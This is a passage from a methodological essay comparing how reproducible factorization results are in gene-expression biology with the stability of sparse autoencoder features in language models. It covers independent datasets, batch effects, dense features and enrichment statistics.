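To apply the rule of Kairov and colleagues to SAEs, a researcher would train several at each width and look for the width at which unstable features start to accumulate. At 12 hours per SAE, the time Korznikov and colleagues needed, training ten seeds at each of five widths would take a manageable 600 hours on one graphics processor for a single layer. A classifier might reduce the training needed. Lim and colleagues trained one on six statistics from a single run, and it could tell a stable feature from an unstable one 87% of the time. It worked almost as well on an SAE with a different seed, but to compare widths, it would also have to transfer from one width to another.

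The result would be harder to interpret, because stability also depends on how long the SAE is trained. If wider SAEs need more training, a drop in stability at some width might only mean that training stopped too early. Rare features make this worse, because they get the fewest examples and a wider SAE is likely to have more of them. The rule could then exclude a concept just because it was rare in the training text.

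Stability also can't detect hedging or absorption, because every run uses the same loss, which favours both. A narrow SAE with a lot of hedging could look very stable. Using stability to set the number of active features could even lead us to reduce it when we should increase it, since SAEs with fewer active features tend to be more stable and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that most SAEs already have too few.

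Checking whether features are conserved across SAE widths would catch some of these errors, but only if researchers compare activities as well as decoder vectors. Absorption changes the general feature's encoder but leaves its decoder vector almost unchanged. The feature for female words could therefore have a nearly perfect decoder match in a wider SAE and still not activate on "Lily".

So stability is a poor guide to the width of an SAE, but it can still help to rank the features within one. Kairov and colleagues, for example, computed 100 factors and prioritized the most stable. This ranking may work well for SAEs, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features in their main experiment reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. A low rank is weak evidence against a rare feature, though, until researchers have trained SAEs on more text that contains the concept.

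## Do the same factors appear in independent datasets?

Repeated runs on one dataset share the same patients, laboratory and measurement errors, so a factor that depends on a peculiarity of that sample can reappear each time. A separately collected dataset is a harder test because it has different patients and usually different equipment. A factor that appears in both datasets can't come from a peculiarity of only one, though it could still come from a technical fault they share.

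### Linking each factor to its closest match

*Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes* (Cantini, Kairov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether PCA, NMF and ICA find the same factors in independent datasets, using 14 datasets of colorectal tumours, 8 of breast tumours and 4 of ovarian tumours. One of the versions of ICA it tested, stabilized ICA, favours factors that recur across reruns, as Kairov and colleagues did.

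They factorized each dataset separately and compared the datasets two at a time. They linked two factors from different datasets if each was the other's closest match, judged by the correlation between their gene weights. Biologists call such a pair a reciprocal best hit, and they use the same rule to find corresponding genes in two species. The links from all pairs of datasets make up a best-match graph. Ideally, a process active in all 14 colorectal datasets would appear as 14 factors, each linked to the other 13.

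In colorectal cancer, each method produced about 970 factors. Stabilized ICA left 65 of its factors (6.7%) without any link, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for PCA. It also had 2,900 links, roughly 1,000 more than the other methods, so its average factor had about six partners out of a possible 13.

These counts are less informative than they look, because the rule has no minimum correlation. Suppose two datasets have 70 factors each, and all the gene weights are random. Two factors are linked if their correlation is the highest of the 139 that involve either factor, which has a probability of 1/139. With 4,900 possible pairs, we would expect about 35 links, so half of the random factors in each dataset would be linked. The chance that a factor has no links to any of 13 other datasets would be about 1 in 8,000, and the whole graph would have around 3,000 links. By these two measures, random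 factors would score about as well as stabilized ICA or better. Real factors probably have fewer links because several factors in one dataset can have the same closest match in another, and only one of them can be linked to it.

The shape of the graph is better evidence. If the factors were random, and A was linked to B and B to C, then A would hardly ever be linked to C. Stabilized ICA produced many groups in which nearly all the factors were linked to one another, much more clearly than NMF or PCA did. Many of the groups also corresponded to something recognizable, such as cell division, B cells or the patient's sex. With PCA, only the first few factors formed a dense group. The factorizations are public, as *Results of matrix factorization decompositions* (2022), so it would be easy to add a random baseline.

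ICA did much worse when Cantini and colleagues made the activities, rather than the gene weights, independent. SAEs also constrain the activities, but they have far more samples, so they may not have the same problem.

For comparison, Cantini and colleagues also tried a method that factorizes all the colorectal datasets together and maximizes the correlations between them. It produced 3,730 links. This suggests roughly how high the count can go, but it isn't evidence of reproducibility, because the method is designed to make the datasets agree.

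### Why a real factor can go missing

All four ovarian datasets contain the same 418 tumour samples, measured with three kinds of microarray and with RNA sequencing, so any disagreement must come from the measuring technology or the factorization itself. Stabilized ICA again did best, with 390 links, but their average correlation was only 0.396, which means one factor's weights account for about 16% of the variance in the other's. Cantini and colleagues conclude from all three cancers that microarrays and RNA sequencing give similar factors. That seems generous for the average factor, although weak links between noisy factors probably lower the average correlation. Even close agreement between these datasets wouldn't show whether the factors exist in other patients.

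Missing matches are easier to explain in the bacterium *E. coli*, because biologists know many of the proteins that switch its genes on and off. *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets* (Sastry, Hu and colleagues, 2021) applied ICA to five *E. coli* datasets with 56 to 278 samples each. The paper defined a module as the genes with large weights in a factor. It used the best-match rule but dropped links with a correlation below 0.3. Random weights on 3,880 genes would almost never reach that level, so the cutoff removes chance links.

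Of the 336 modules, 151 (45%) had a match in at least one other dataset. Only five groups of modules covered all five datasets, and nine more covered three or four.

One of the five groups consists of genes for using sulfur. On average, each version of this module shared 87% of its genes with the others. But the version from the smallest dataset also contained many genes for making other amino acids, which had separate modules in the other datasets. A weighted sum of ten modules from the largest dataset accounted for 47% of the variation in this version. The best-match rule can't detect such combinations because it allows each module only one partner per dataset. The other nine modules therefore appear to be missing from the smallest dataset, although part of their signal is there.

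Other modules were missing because the experiments never triggered them, and ICA can't find a module for a regulator whose activity never changes. The datasets covered different conditions, such as a range of nutrients in one and strains that had evolved to resist antibiotics in another.

When Sastry and colleagues pooled all 802 samples, ICA found 181 modules, and 75% of them matched a module from at least one of the original datasets. Another 21 modules corresponded to regulators that ICA had not separated in any single dataset. Pooling therefore helps find more factors, but it isn't an independent test, since the pooled data include the original datasets.

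Bacteria are also a favourable case for ICA. According to *The iModulon framework*, a review of this work, about two thirds of the *E. coli* genes controlled by such proteins have only one or two known regulators. The modules therefore overlap little, which suits ICA's independence assumption. If only 45% of modules recur even here, a low recurrence rate for SAE features isn't enough to dismiss them.

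### Gene lists that barely overlapped

In the early 2000s, several groups published lists of genes that predicted the course of breast cancer, but the lists shared very few genes. One list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a list of 231 and 2 with a third list.

Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, showed that the gene lists would disagree even without the differences in patients and microarrays that seemed to explain the disagreement. They took one dataset of 96 patients and the method behind one of the lists, which ranks genes by their correlation with survival in about 77 patients and keeps the top 70. With different selections of 77 patients, two lists shared 33.7 of their 70 genes on average, although any two selections had at least 58 patients in common. When they drew patients with replacement to imitate separate groups of patients, the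 overlap fell to 12.2 genes, still well above the roughly one gene that two random lists would share.

Ein-Dor and colleagues trace the instability to three properties of the data. Many genes are correlated with survival (1,234 of the 5,852, about 10% of which are expected to be false positives). The correlations of the best genes are all similar, between about 0.3 and 0.5. And with 77 patients, a correlation typically has a random error of about 0.1, which is enough to reshuffle the ranking. Seven sets of 70 lower-ranked genes, the last from ranks 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70.

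More patients should make the ranking more stable. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half of their genes (*Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, 2006). Jacobovic objects that the calculation's statistical assumptions are doubtful and that the number may be too high (*Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, 2017).

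However, the forecast was fairly close in the one range where someone has tested it. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets, drew random groups from the 1,372 patients and listed the top 100 genes for each group. The overlap between two lists was 1.3% for groups of 100 patients and 16.6% for groups of 600. The forecast was a 20% overlap for groups of 500 to 800. The overlap for groups with no patients in common is probably lower than 16.6%, because two random groups of 600 out of 1,372 share about 260 patients.

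The predictions were much more stable than the lists. With 300 patients per group, predictions from two lists agreed for about 95% of new patients. But even with 500 patients, the best method was wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Factors are less fragile than these lists because the correlation between two metagenes uses all the weights, so a few changes in rank hardly affect it. But if a biologist reports only a factor's top genes, that list is fragile too.

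### Comparing patients instead of genes

Colorectal cancer research had a similar problem. Six groups had published systems that divided tumours into three to six subtypes. All six systems had one subtype in which many tumours have faulty DNA repair and one with high activity of genes typical of connective tissue, but the other subtypes differed between systems.

The groups formed a consortium and published their results in *The Consensus Molecular Subtypes of Colorectal Cancer* (Guinney, Dienstmann and colleagues, 2015). Each group applied its own system to the same 18 datasets, which covered 4,151 patients, so each patient had six labels. The consortium measured the similarity of two labels by dividing the number of patients with both labels by the number with either. By this measure, the six systems' 27 labels formed four clusters, which became the consensus subtypes. For 78% of the patients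 it analysed, most of the six labels were in the same cluster. A classifier trained on these patients could place some of the others, and the remaining 13% seemed to be mixtures.

This is good evidence that the six systems picked up related patterns, since the research groups developed them with different data and methods. It is weaker evidence that there are four distinct kinds of tumour. All six groups assumed that subtypes exist, and the patients without a clear label were scattered between the four subtypes, as we would expect if tumours vary continuously. In the best-match graph of Cantini and colleagues, the subtype with connective-tissue genes corresponded to two separate factors, one for smooth muscle and one for a type of connective-tissue cell. A subtype can therefore combine processes that a factorization separates.

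The subtypes a study finds also depend on which tumours are in its data. Two of the four subtypes make up 14% and 13% of original tumours in the bowel. *Integrated molecular subtyping defines a curable oligometastatic state in colorectal liver metastasis* reports that they made up only 1% and 0% of the liver tumours in 93 patients whose cancer had spread there. A study of liver tumours alone would probably have missed both.

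The consortium compared labels for the same patients rather than lists of genes, so its method would also work for two language models given the same text.

### The same model on different text

For a neural network, independent data can mean activations from the same model on another text corpus, from a model trained again from new random weights, or from a different model.

The right test of a claim about one model is whether it holds on another corpus. If Gemma-2-2B has a feature for legal language, an SAE should find it in activations from web pages as well as from books, provided that both contain enough legal text. Changing the corpus is like growing the same bacteria under new conditions. The claim doesn't depend on whether Llama also has the feature.

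There is little direct evidence on whether SAEs trained on independent datasets learn the same features. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs agreed well across two collections of text, but they started from the same seed. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on several corpora but measured only how many features two seeds shared within each corpus. For Pythia 2.8B, the shared fraction was 29% on text the model had generated, 22% on each of two collections of instructions with answers, and 13% on a third.

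Cho and colleagues argue that features are less stable when the text is unlike the model's training data, but the evidence is mixed. On the smaller Pythia 1.4B, three of the four corpora gave nearly the same result, about 71%. In five other models, self-generated text had no clear advantage over ordinary web text. So the corpus can affect stability, but the reason is unclear.

A clean test would be to train SAEs with several seeds on each of two corpora. If features agreed less across corpora than across seeds within one corpus, the difference would be due to the text. Some difference would be normal, because a corpus may lack a concept. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes features from specialist text that a general-purpose SAE may miss, much as some *E. coli* modules appear only under certain conditions.

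The amount of text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same stream of web text. In the table, a feature is shared if it meets Paulo and Belrose's definition. To have a counterpart, it only has to be matched to the same partner by both its encoder and decoder vectors, however low the similarity.

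| Tokens (Gemma-2-2B) | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | L1: counterpart | L1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, but at 5 million tokens almost none of the BatchTopK features were shared. Similarly, it took far less data for Kim's breast cancer gene lists to agree in their predictions than in their genes.

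Finding a counterpart for a feature doesn't show that the two represent the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the automatic description of one feature was about medical topics, especially cancer, while the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. A pair with a similarity above 0.8 had nearly identical descriptions, both about comparative adjectives.

Even the figures for shared features may overstate the agreement to expect between independent datasets. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs, such as feature 2782 in each. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values, and starting from the same values can itself produce agreement. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of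 training steps fixed, but they also used each activation only once and kept the batch size the same, so the SAEs with less data probably trained for fewer steps.

### Retrained models and different models

If a feature reappears when researchers retrain a model on the same text from new random weights, it probably results from the text and the architecture rather than from chance events during training. Evidence on this is even scarcer, perhaps because retraining a language model is expensive.

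The closest studies compare a model with an altered copy of itself. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines models after pruning, which removes some of their weights. It links features by the same rule as a best-match graph, with a minimum similarity of 0.7, and finds that the number of surviving features depends on the pruning method. But a pruned model inherits its remaining weights from the original, so the two aren't independent. The baseline was also very low, as two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, compared with the 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found.

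A claim about language models in general has to be tested on different models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models split text into tokens differently, so the study divided the text into stretches that end at the same point for all four. It trained a separate SAE on each model and paired the features whose activities were most strongly correlated. It also trained one shared SAE, which has a single list of features but a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

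The activations of a shared feature correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of paired features from the separate SAEs. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the typical correlation for the separate SAEs was at most 0.56. Most features that an SAE finds in one model therefore have at best a loose counterpart in another.

The shared SAE explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for the separate ones. But its training encourages agreement, as the joint factorization of the colorectal datasets did. All four models have to use the same active features for each stretch of text, and the loss is lower when each model's feature activities also reconstruct the other models' activations. The result shows that one dictionary can describe all four models fairly well, but not that an SAE trained on each model alone would learn the same dictionary.

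Agreement between models can be misleading when they jointly determine which features are active. In that setting, SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, had higher correlations than SharedSAE. When each model determined its active features alone, SPARC's correlations fell below SharedSAE's, and the variance it explained in Gemma dropped from 63% to 25%. SharedSAE does better in this second test because, half of the time during training, a single model determines the active features for all four.

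Ognev and colleagues have stronger evidence from models added later. They kept the list of features fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder, and the reconstruction was nearly as good as with a separate SAE. The features therefore work for models that had no influence on them. However, the new encoder learns to reproduce the features selected for the original models, so we still don't know what an independent SAE would find.

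Groups of features may recur more reliably than individual features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues in which SAE features spanned similar spaces across language models. This would fit the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features changed from seed to seed but stayed in roughly the same subspace. So far, there is better evidence that models share a common structure than that they share individual features.

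## Could a factor that keeps reappearing be an artefact?

A factor that reappears in every run and in many independent datasets can still be an artefact of how researchers produced or analysed the data. Laboratories share equipment and habits, and a bias in the factorization method affects the results on every dataset.

For example, one group of matching factors that Cantini and colleagues found across colorectal datasets follows GC content, the share of the letters G and C in a gene's sequence, which affects how well laboratory methods copy and detect the gene. They label this group technical and give the patient's sex the same label, although men and women really do differ in gene activity. Sex is a real cause that a cancer researcher may not care about, not a fault in the measurement. SAE researchers have had trouble telling real causes that don't interest them from measurement faults.

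### Samples processed together

Laboratories process samples in batches, perhaps on different days. Reagents, temperature and ozone levels can differ between batches, which shifts the measured levels of many genes at once. Normalization adjusts the overall distribution of each sample, but it doesn't remove these shifts because they are larger for some genes than for others.

Batch effects are often larger than the biological differences. Across nine public datasets from several technologies, between 32% and 99.5% of the measured quantities were associated with the processing date or group, and in every dataset one of the leading principal components correlated strongly with it. In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. But the laboratory had processed the two populations' samples largely at different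 times, and comparing two processing dates within one population gave even more differences.

### The number of genes detected in a cell

A single cell contains very little RNA, so sequencing misses many of its active genes. The share of genes detected ranged from under 1% to 65% in 15 single-cell datasets. This share tends to dominate the first principal components. In the 888 cells of *Characterizing and inferring quantitative cell cycle phase in single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* (2020), it accounted for 39% of the variance of the first component and 25% of the second. *A general and flexible method for signal extraction from single-cell RNA-seq data* (2018) shows that it can dominate the first components even after normalization.

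Part of the effect comes from taking logarithms, which biologists usually do before running PCA. Suppose normalization has given two cells the same total count of 12 over four genes, with counts of 3, 3, 3 and 3 in the first cell and 6, 6, 0 and 0 in the second. After applying log₂(x + 1), the average is 2 in the first cell and about 1.4 in the second. A difference in the average involves many genes, so it easily becomes the largest component.

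A component that reflects a technical artefact can look like a discovery. In one dataset, 118 cells from a single tumour formed two clear clusters, one for each of the two sequencing machines used. The share of genes detected differed substantially between the machines.

However, a cell may also have few detected genes because it uses few. *Modeling Bi-modality Improves Characterization of Cell Cycle on Gene Expression* (2014) treats the component as technical, partly because it was at right angles to the components for cell-cycle phase and cell line. That argument is weak because PCA puts all its components at right angles to each other. A better argument in the paper is that many of the steps that turn a cell's RNA into measurable DNA can vary from cell to cell.

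### Average expression in NMF

The factorization method can also produce a recurring artefact. Cantini and colleagues noticed that their NMF metagenes were strongly biased towards the average expression of each gene. Before PCA or ICA, biologists subtract each gene's average so that the factors describe only differences between samples. They can't do this before NMF because it would create negative numbers, which NMF doesn't allow. The metagenes therefore have to reproduce the average too, and part of it ends up in many of them, just as pieces of the torso ended up in the limb factors of the stick-figure drawings.

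This makes metagenes look more reproducible than they are. If two metagenes from different hospitals are each half average profile and half something unrelated, their correlation will be 0.5. Cantini and colleagues therefore regressed each metagene on the average profile and compared only what was left. This corrects the comparison but leaves the factorization unchanged. They also tried normalizing the data differently before running NMF, but that made the metagenes less reproducible.

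SAEs should be less prone to this particular bias, because the constant vector in the decoder can absorb the average activation.

### The "neural" brain tumour

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain cancer in adults. In *An integrated genomic analysis identifies clinically relevant subtypes of glioblastoma*, Verhaak, Hoadley and colleagues (2010) clustered 200 of these tumours and two samples of normal brain by gene expression and found four subtypes. In one of them, which they called neural, genes typical of neurons were highly active.

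The evidence for four subtypes looked strong. Clustering became more stable up to four groups but no further, and the boundaries between them were statistically significant. A classifier found the same subtypes in similar proportions among 260 tumours from four other studies. The subtypes weren't associated with batch, sample quality or the share of tumour cells that pathologists saw under the microscope. Their proportions did differ between hospitals, and 18 of the 27 most typical neural samples came from one hospital, but Verhaak and colleagues attributed this to differences in the hospitals' patients, especially their age. *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?* (2011) also found no obvious grouping by batch or hospital.

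The original data contained two warning signs. Both normal brain samples fell into the neural subtype, and when researchers grew pieces of patients' tumours in mice, they saw the other three subtypes but not the neural one.

In *Tumor evolution of glioma intrinsic gene expression subtype associates with immunological changes*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis using only genes that seemed specific to tumour cells. They started with genes detected in at least 5% of 596 individual tumour cells. They then removed genes that were more active in tumour samples than in cell cultures grown from the same tumours, and genes that were more active at a tumour's edge, where at most 10% of cells are cancerous, than in its core. NMF on 369 tumours now gave three subtypes, none of which matched the neural one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the neural samples contained normal brain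 tissue, which would also explain why this was the only subtype without characteristic mutations.

The new analysis is less decisive than it looks. Its filter removes a neuron gene whenever normal brain expresses it more than the tumour does, even if the tumour cells express it too, so it might also have removed a real neural subtype. The results from the mice and the normal samples are better evidence for contamination.

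Some of these tumours may still have neural features. *A prognostic neural epigenetic signature in high-grade glioma* (2024) describes a neural pattern in chemical marks on the DNA that was stronger in samples with a higher share of tumour cells. Contamination would make it weaker in those samples. The review *Cancer neuroscience and glioma* (2025) reports that patients with a strong neural pattern had shorter survival in a dataset of over 5,000. This suggests that the contamination may have hidden a smaller real signal, though it doesn't revalidate the 2010 subtype, which was based on gene expression.

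Unlike a batch effect, the factor reflected neurons that were actually in the samples. It described the tissue accurately and was misleading only if taken to describe the cancer itself.

### Accounting for known causes

The simplest precaution is to record how each sample was handled and correlate every factor with the records. *Controlling technical variation amongst 6693 patient microarrays of the randomized MINDACT trial* (2020) notes that changes such as a new buffer for extracting RNA typically show up in the top components, so a biologist can check those first. But this check only catches causes that somebody recorded well. The glioblastoma researchers had a record of tumour purity, and it didn't reveal the problem.

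It is better to prevent the confusion by balancing the design. *Discovery and characterization of variance QTLs in human induced pluripotent stem cells* (2019) used 7,585 sequenced cells from 54 people. Each plate held cells from several people, and different plates held cells from the same person, which made it possible to separate the effect of the person from that of the plate. If a laboratory processes all tumours on Monday and all normal samples on Tuesday, the data show only the sum of the tumour effect and the Monday effect. This is the problem of two features that always occur together, and no later correction can solve it.

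A third option is to build the known causes into the factorization. Capraz, Vöhringer and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised Omics Factor Analysis (SOFA) disentangles known and latent sources of variation* (2026), reserve one factor for each known variable, such as sex, cancer type or batch. For a variable y with its reserved factor c, the model adds to the usual X ≈ DZ the requirement that

y_j ≈ g(α + β z_cj)

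in every sample j, where α and β are learned constants and g converts the result to the right type, such as a probability for a yes-or-no variable. A guided factor therefore has to help reconstruct the data and predict its variable at the same time. The remaining, unguided factors are free to describe whatever is left.

Capraz and colleagues used SOFA to fit 12 factors to 2,599 samples from five cancers of the breast and female reproductive organs. They guided five of the factors by cancer type, so the other seven carried little information about it. One of those seven ran from immune activity to cell division and was not specific to any one cancer. The 5% of patients with the highest values on this factor had a median survival of 1,701 days, compared with 2,888 days for the half with the lowest values. This pattern would be harder to see in an ordinary factorization, where more factors would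 also reflect cancer type.

Capraz and colleagues warn that unguided factors can still be technical artefacts. In one of their examples, they analysed 45,549 brain cells from 12 donors at six stages of development and guided 13 factors by cell type. One of the two unguided factors separated microglia, the brain's immune cells, expressing inflammation genes from those expressing migration genes. It was mostly active in cells from adolescents, which they connect to brain development. But there were only two donors per stage on average, so the factor could also reflect how the laboratory handled one or two brains. Capraz and colleagues recommend checking factors in independent data.

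### Correction can remove real signal

Suppose a laboratory processes 80 tumours and 20 normal samples on Monday, and 20 tumours and 80 normal samples on Tuesday. A gene's level is 10 in tumours and 0 in normal tissue on both days, so its average is 8 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday. If a biologist subtracts each day's average to remove a suspected batch effect, the tumours average 3.2 and the normal samples average −3.2. The difference has shrunk from 10 to 6.4, although there was no batch effect.

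Estimating the effects of day and tissue together would recover the full 10, but this requires knowing which samples are tumours, and someone looking for unknown subtypes doesn't have such labels. In *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) accept that any correction will lose some biology and let the user limit that risk. SOFA has a similar problem because a guided factor can hide an unknown one that nearly coincides with the guiding variable. Capraz and colleagues suggest fitting the model with and without that variable. Many other correction methods exist, but *Revisiting batch effect correction* (2026) argues that the problem is still ill-defined.

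### Position, format and frequency in neural networks

Interpretability researchers choose the text, cut it into pieces and decide how much of each kind to include. All of this can affect the features, even though activations don't depend on reagents or technicians. These researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they know the exact position, frequency and source of every token.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether features in Gemma-2-2B track position. On 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, they correlated how strongly each activation vector points in a feature's direction with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. They found features that tracked each distance. This information is useful to the model, which needs the length of a sentence so far to predict where it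 will end.

These features are therefore real, though a researcher looking for concepts may not want them. The ones that track the start of the input are most like a batch effect, because the input starts wherever somebody cut the text. Cutting it elsewhere changes their activity on the same word, even though the model really can track position.

Format is easy to test because researchers can change it without changing the words. When Sun and colleagues added line breaks purely for formatting, the features for paragraph position did not respond to them. These features seem to track real paragraphs, for which line breaks were only a proxy.

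Token frequency affects how an SAE uses its dictionary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that 76% of the features in an SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 respond to a single token on its own. The SAE also reconstructs common sequences of tokens more accurately and with fewer active features. The suggested reason is that common sequences dominate the training data. The single-token features aren't false, since a network does need to know which token it is reading, but the 76% may reflect the statistics of the text more than what the eighth layer does. The proposed remedy, which resembles SOFA, gives the SAE a separate learned vector for each token so that its features can describe the rest. The unstable features found by Gerasimov and colleagues, many of which were about spelling, might be a good test of this design.

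Frequency can also distort comparisons between features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether stable features are easier to interpret in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The first comparison matched stable and unstable features by how often they were active and found no difference. But the matching had selected very frequent features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a correlation, partly because features for single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are both stable and interpretable by construction. The researchers then focused on less frequent features, where an earlier measure had suggested the effect was strongest. That is reasonable for exploration, but the result needs to be confirmed on features that were not used to make that choice.

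### The training corpus

The features an SAE learns depend on the text it is trained on. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on broad text uses its limited number of features on common, generic patterns. They instead trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained up to 20% more variance. Unsurprisingly, specialist training helps with specialist text. A missing medical feature in a general SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

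The medical corpus also confounds subject with format, a problem a biologist would recognize. It consists entirely of medical questions and answers, so a feature that is active throughout could represent either medicine or the question-and-answer format. Running the SAE on medical articles and on questions about cooking would show which.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

SAE features are supposed to activate rarely, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and these dense features are hard to label. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes changing the sparsity penalty to get rid of them. A reader objected in a comment that the model itself might use some directions nearly all the time. Splitting such a direction into rarer features could raise interpretability scores while describing the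 model less accurately.

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates dense features. They took the dense features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by their vectors from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of rarer features didn't have this effect, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features either.

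If a factor disappears when its direction is removed from the data, the factor comes from the data rather than the algorithm. But a batch effect would pass this test too. For example, if samples processed on Mondays had shifted gene expression measurements, removing the direction of that shift would also remove the factor. In biology, the test therefore can't show whether a factor reflects the cell or how the laboratory processed it. The test settles much more for a network, because the data are the network's own activations.

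Some dense features also have a known function. In the same layer, about a fifth of them raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. Another pair affects how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Others have no fixed meaning. In one text, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another text the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

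However, Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The penalty may be the right treatment for those. There is good evidence that the model has dense directions, but not that every dense feature represents one.

An SAE can misrepresent a dense direction even when the direction is real. Most dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors, because a standard SAE has no negative activities and so needs two features to cover both directions along a line. The SAE creates this split, although the line itself is in the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that individual dense features also vary between seeds, although the subspace they span does not. A stability check on individual features could therefore reject them even though they describe something real.

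### Is the SAE or the model responsible?

The opposite mistake is to trust a stable feature that the SAE has distorted. An SAE with too few active features mixes correlated features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found with artificial data. When they removed the correlation but kept the same true features, the mixing disappeared, so it came entirely from how often the features occurred together.

Such a mixture could reappear with every seed and in every corpus with similar correlations. A researcher can test for this by allowing the SAE more active features, or by training it on text in which the concepts occur independently. The language model stays the same, so a change in the decoder vector must come from the SAE or its training text. If the vector doesn't change, the model is a more likely source, though a bias common to all the SAEs could still be responsible.

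## What does a factor's name prove?

Genes typical of neurons were highly active in the "neural" brain tumours, so the name was accurate, but it still misled people about the cancer. Most names rest on the same kind of evidence, either a factor's top genes or a feature's top passages. How much such a name proves depends on how often people would also find a name for a meaningless factor, and how much of the factor the name covers.

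### The enrichment test in numbers

Suppose a biologist has measured 20,000 genes, takes the 100 with the largest weights in a factor, and finds that 8 of them belong to a pathway, a group of genes that work together, with 200 members. The pathway contains 1% of all genes, so 100 genes drawn at random would include one of its members on average. The probability of drawing exactly x of them is

C(200, x) × C(19,800, 100 − x) / C(20,000, 100)

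where C(n, x) is again the number of ways to choose x items out of n. Adding this up for every x from 8 to 100 gives about 7 in a million, a little less than 1 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric test.

That is strong evidence if the biologist picked the factor and the pathway in advance. But biologists usually compare every factor with a whole database of gene sets. With 50 factors and 5,000 gene sets of this size, they run 250,000 tests, and about two would show an overlap of 8 or more even if every factor were a random list of genes.

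The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 2 in ten million, so an overlap must contain at least 10 genes to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false match below 5%, but it rejects many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false matches among those it accepts. It finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × r / 250,000, then accepts the matches with the r smallest p-values. An overlap of 8 genes then passes if at least 37 tests have p-values that small. Chance would account for about two of the 37, or 5%.

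Enrichment tests can disagree even after correction for multiple testing. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to a range of tests that compare groups of samples. Several often found no significant gene sets, and two often found every set significant. This is partly because some test whether a set contains any genes that differ between the groups, while others test whether such genes are more common in the set than among the remaining genes.

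A tiny p-value also doesn't mean the name fits the whole factor. In the example, only 8 of the factor's top 100 genes are among the pathway's 200 genes.

### Correlated genes and uneven databases

The hypergeometric test assumes that genes enter the list independently, but genes tend to rise and fall together. As an extreme case, suppose the 20,000 genes form 2,000 blocks of ten, and all the genes in a block always have the same weight. The top 100 genes are then ten whole blocks, and the pathway is 20 whole blocks. The expected overlap is still one gene, but a single shared block now gives an overlap of 10, and the chance of at least one shared block is nearly 10%. Under the test's assumption, even an overlap of 8 would have a probability of only 7 in a million.

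Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Testing differential expression of gene sets*, simulated less extreme correlations in data for 10,000 genes from 20 subjects, whom they divided into two groups. The genes formed 100 sets of 100, with the same correlation between any two genes in a set. They listed the genes that seemed to differ between the groups and tested each set for enrichment in that list. Because the groups didn't really differ, every significant set was a false positive.

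| Correlation within a set | False positives at a threshold of 0.001 | False positives at a threshold of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.000006 |
| 0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |
| 0.3 | 0.0070 | 0.0012 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

At a correlation of 0.5, about one set in 40 produced a result that should occur in only one set in 100,000. The problem is worst at the strict thresholds researchers need when they run many tests.

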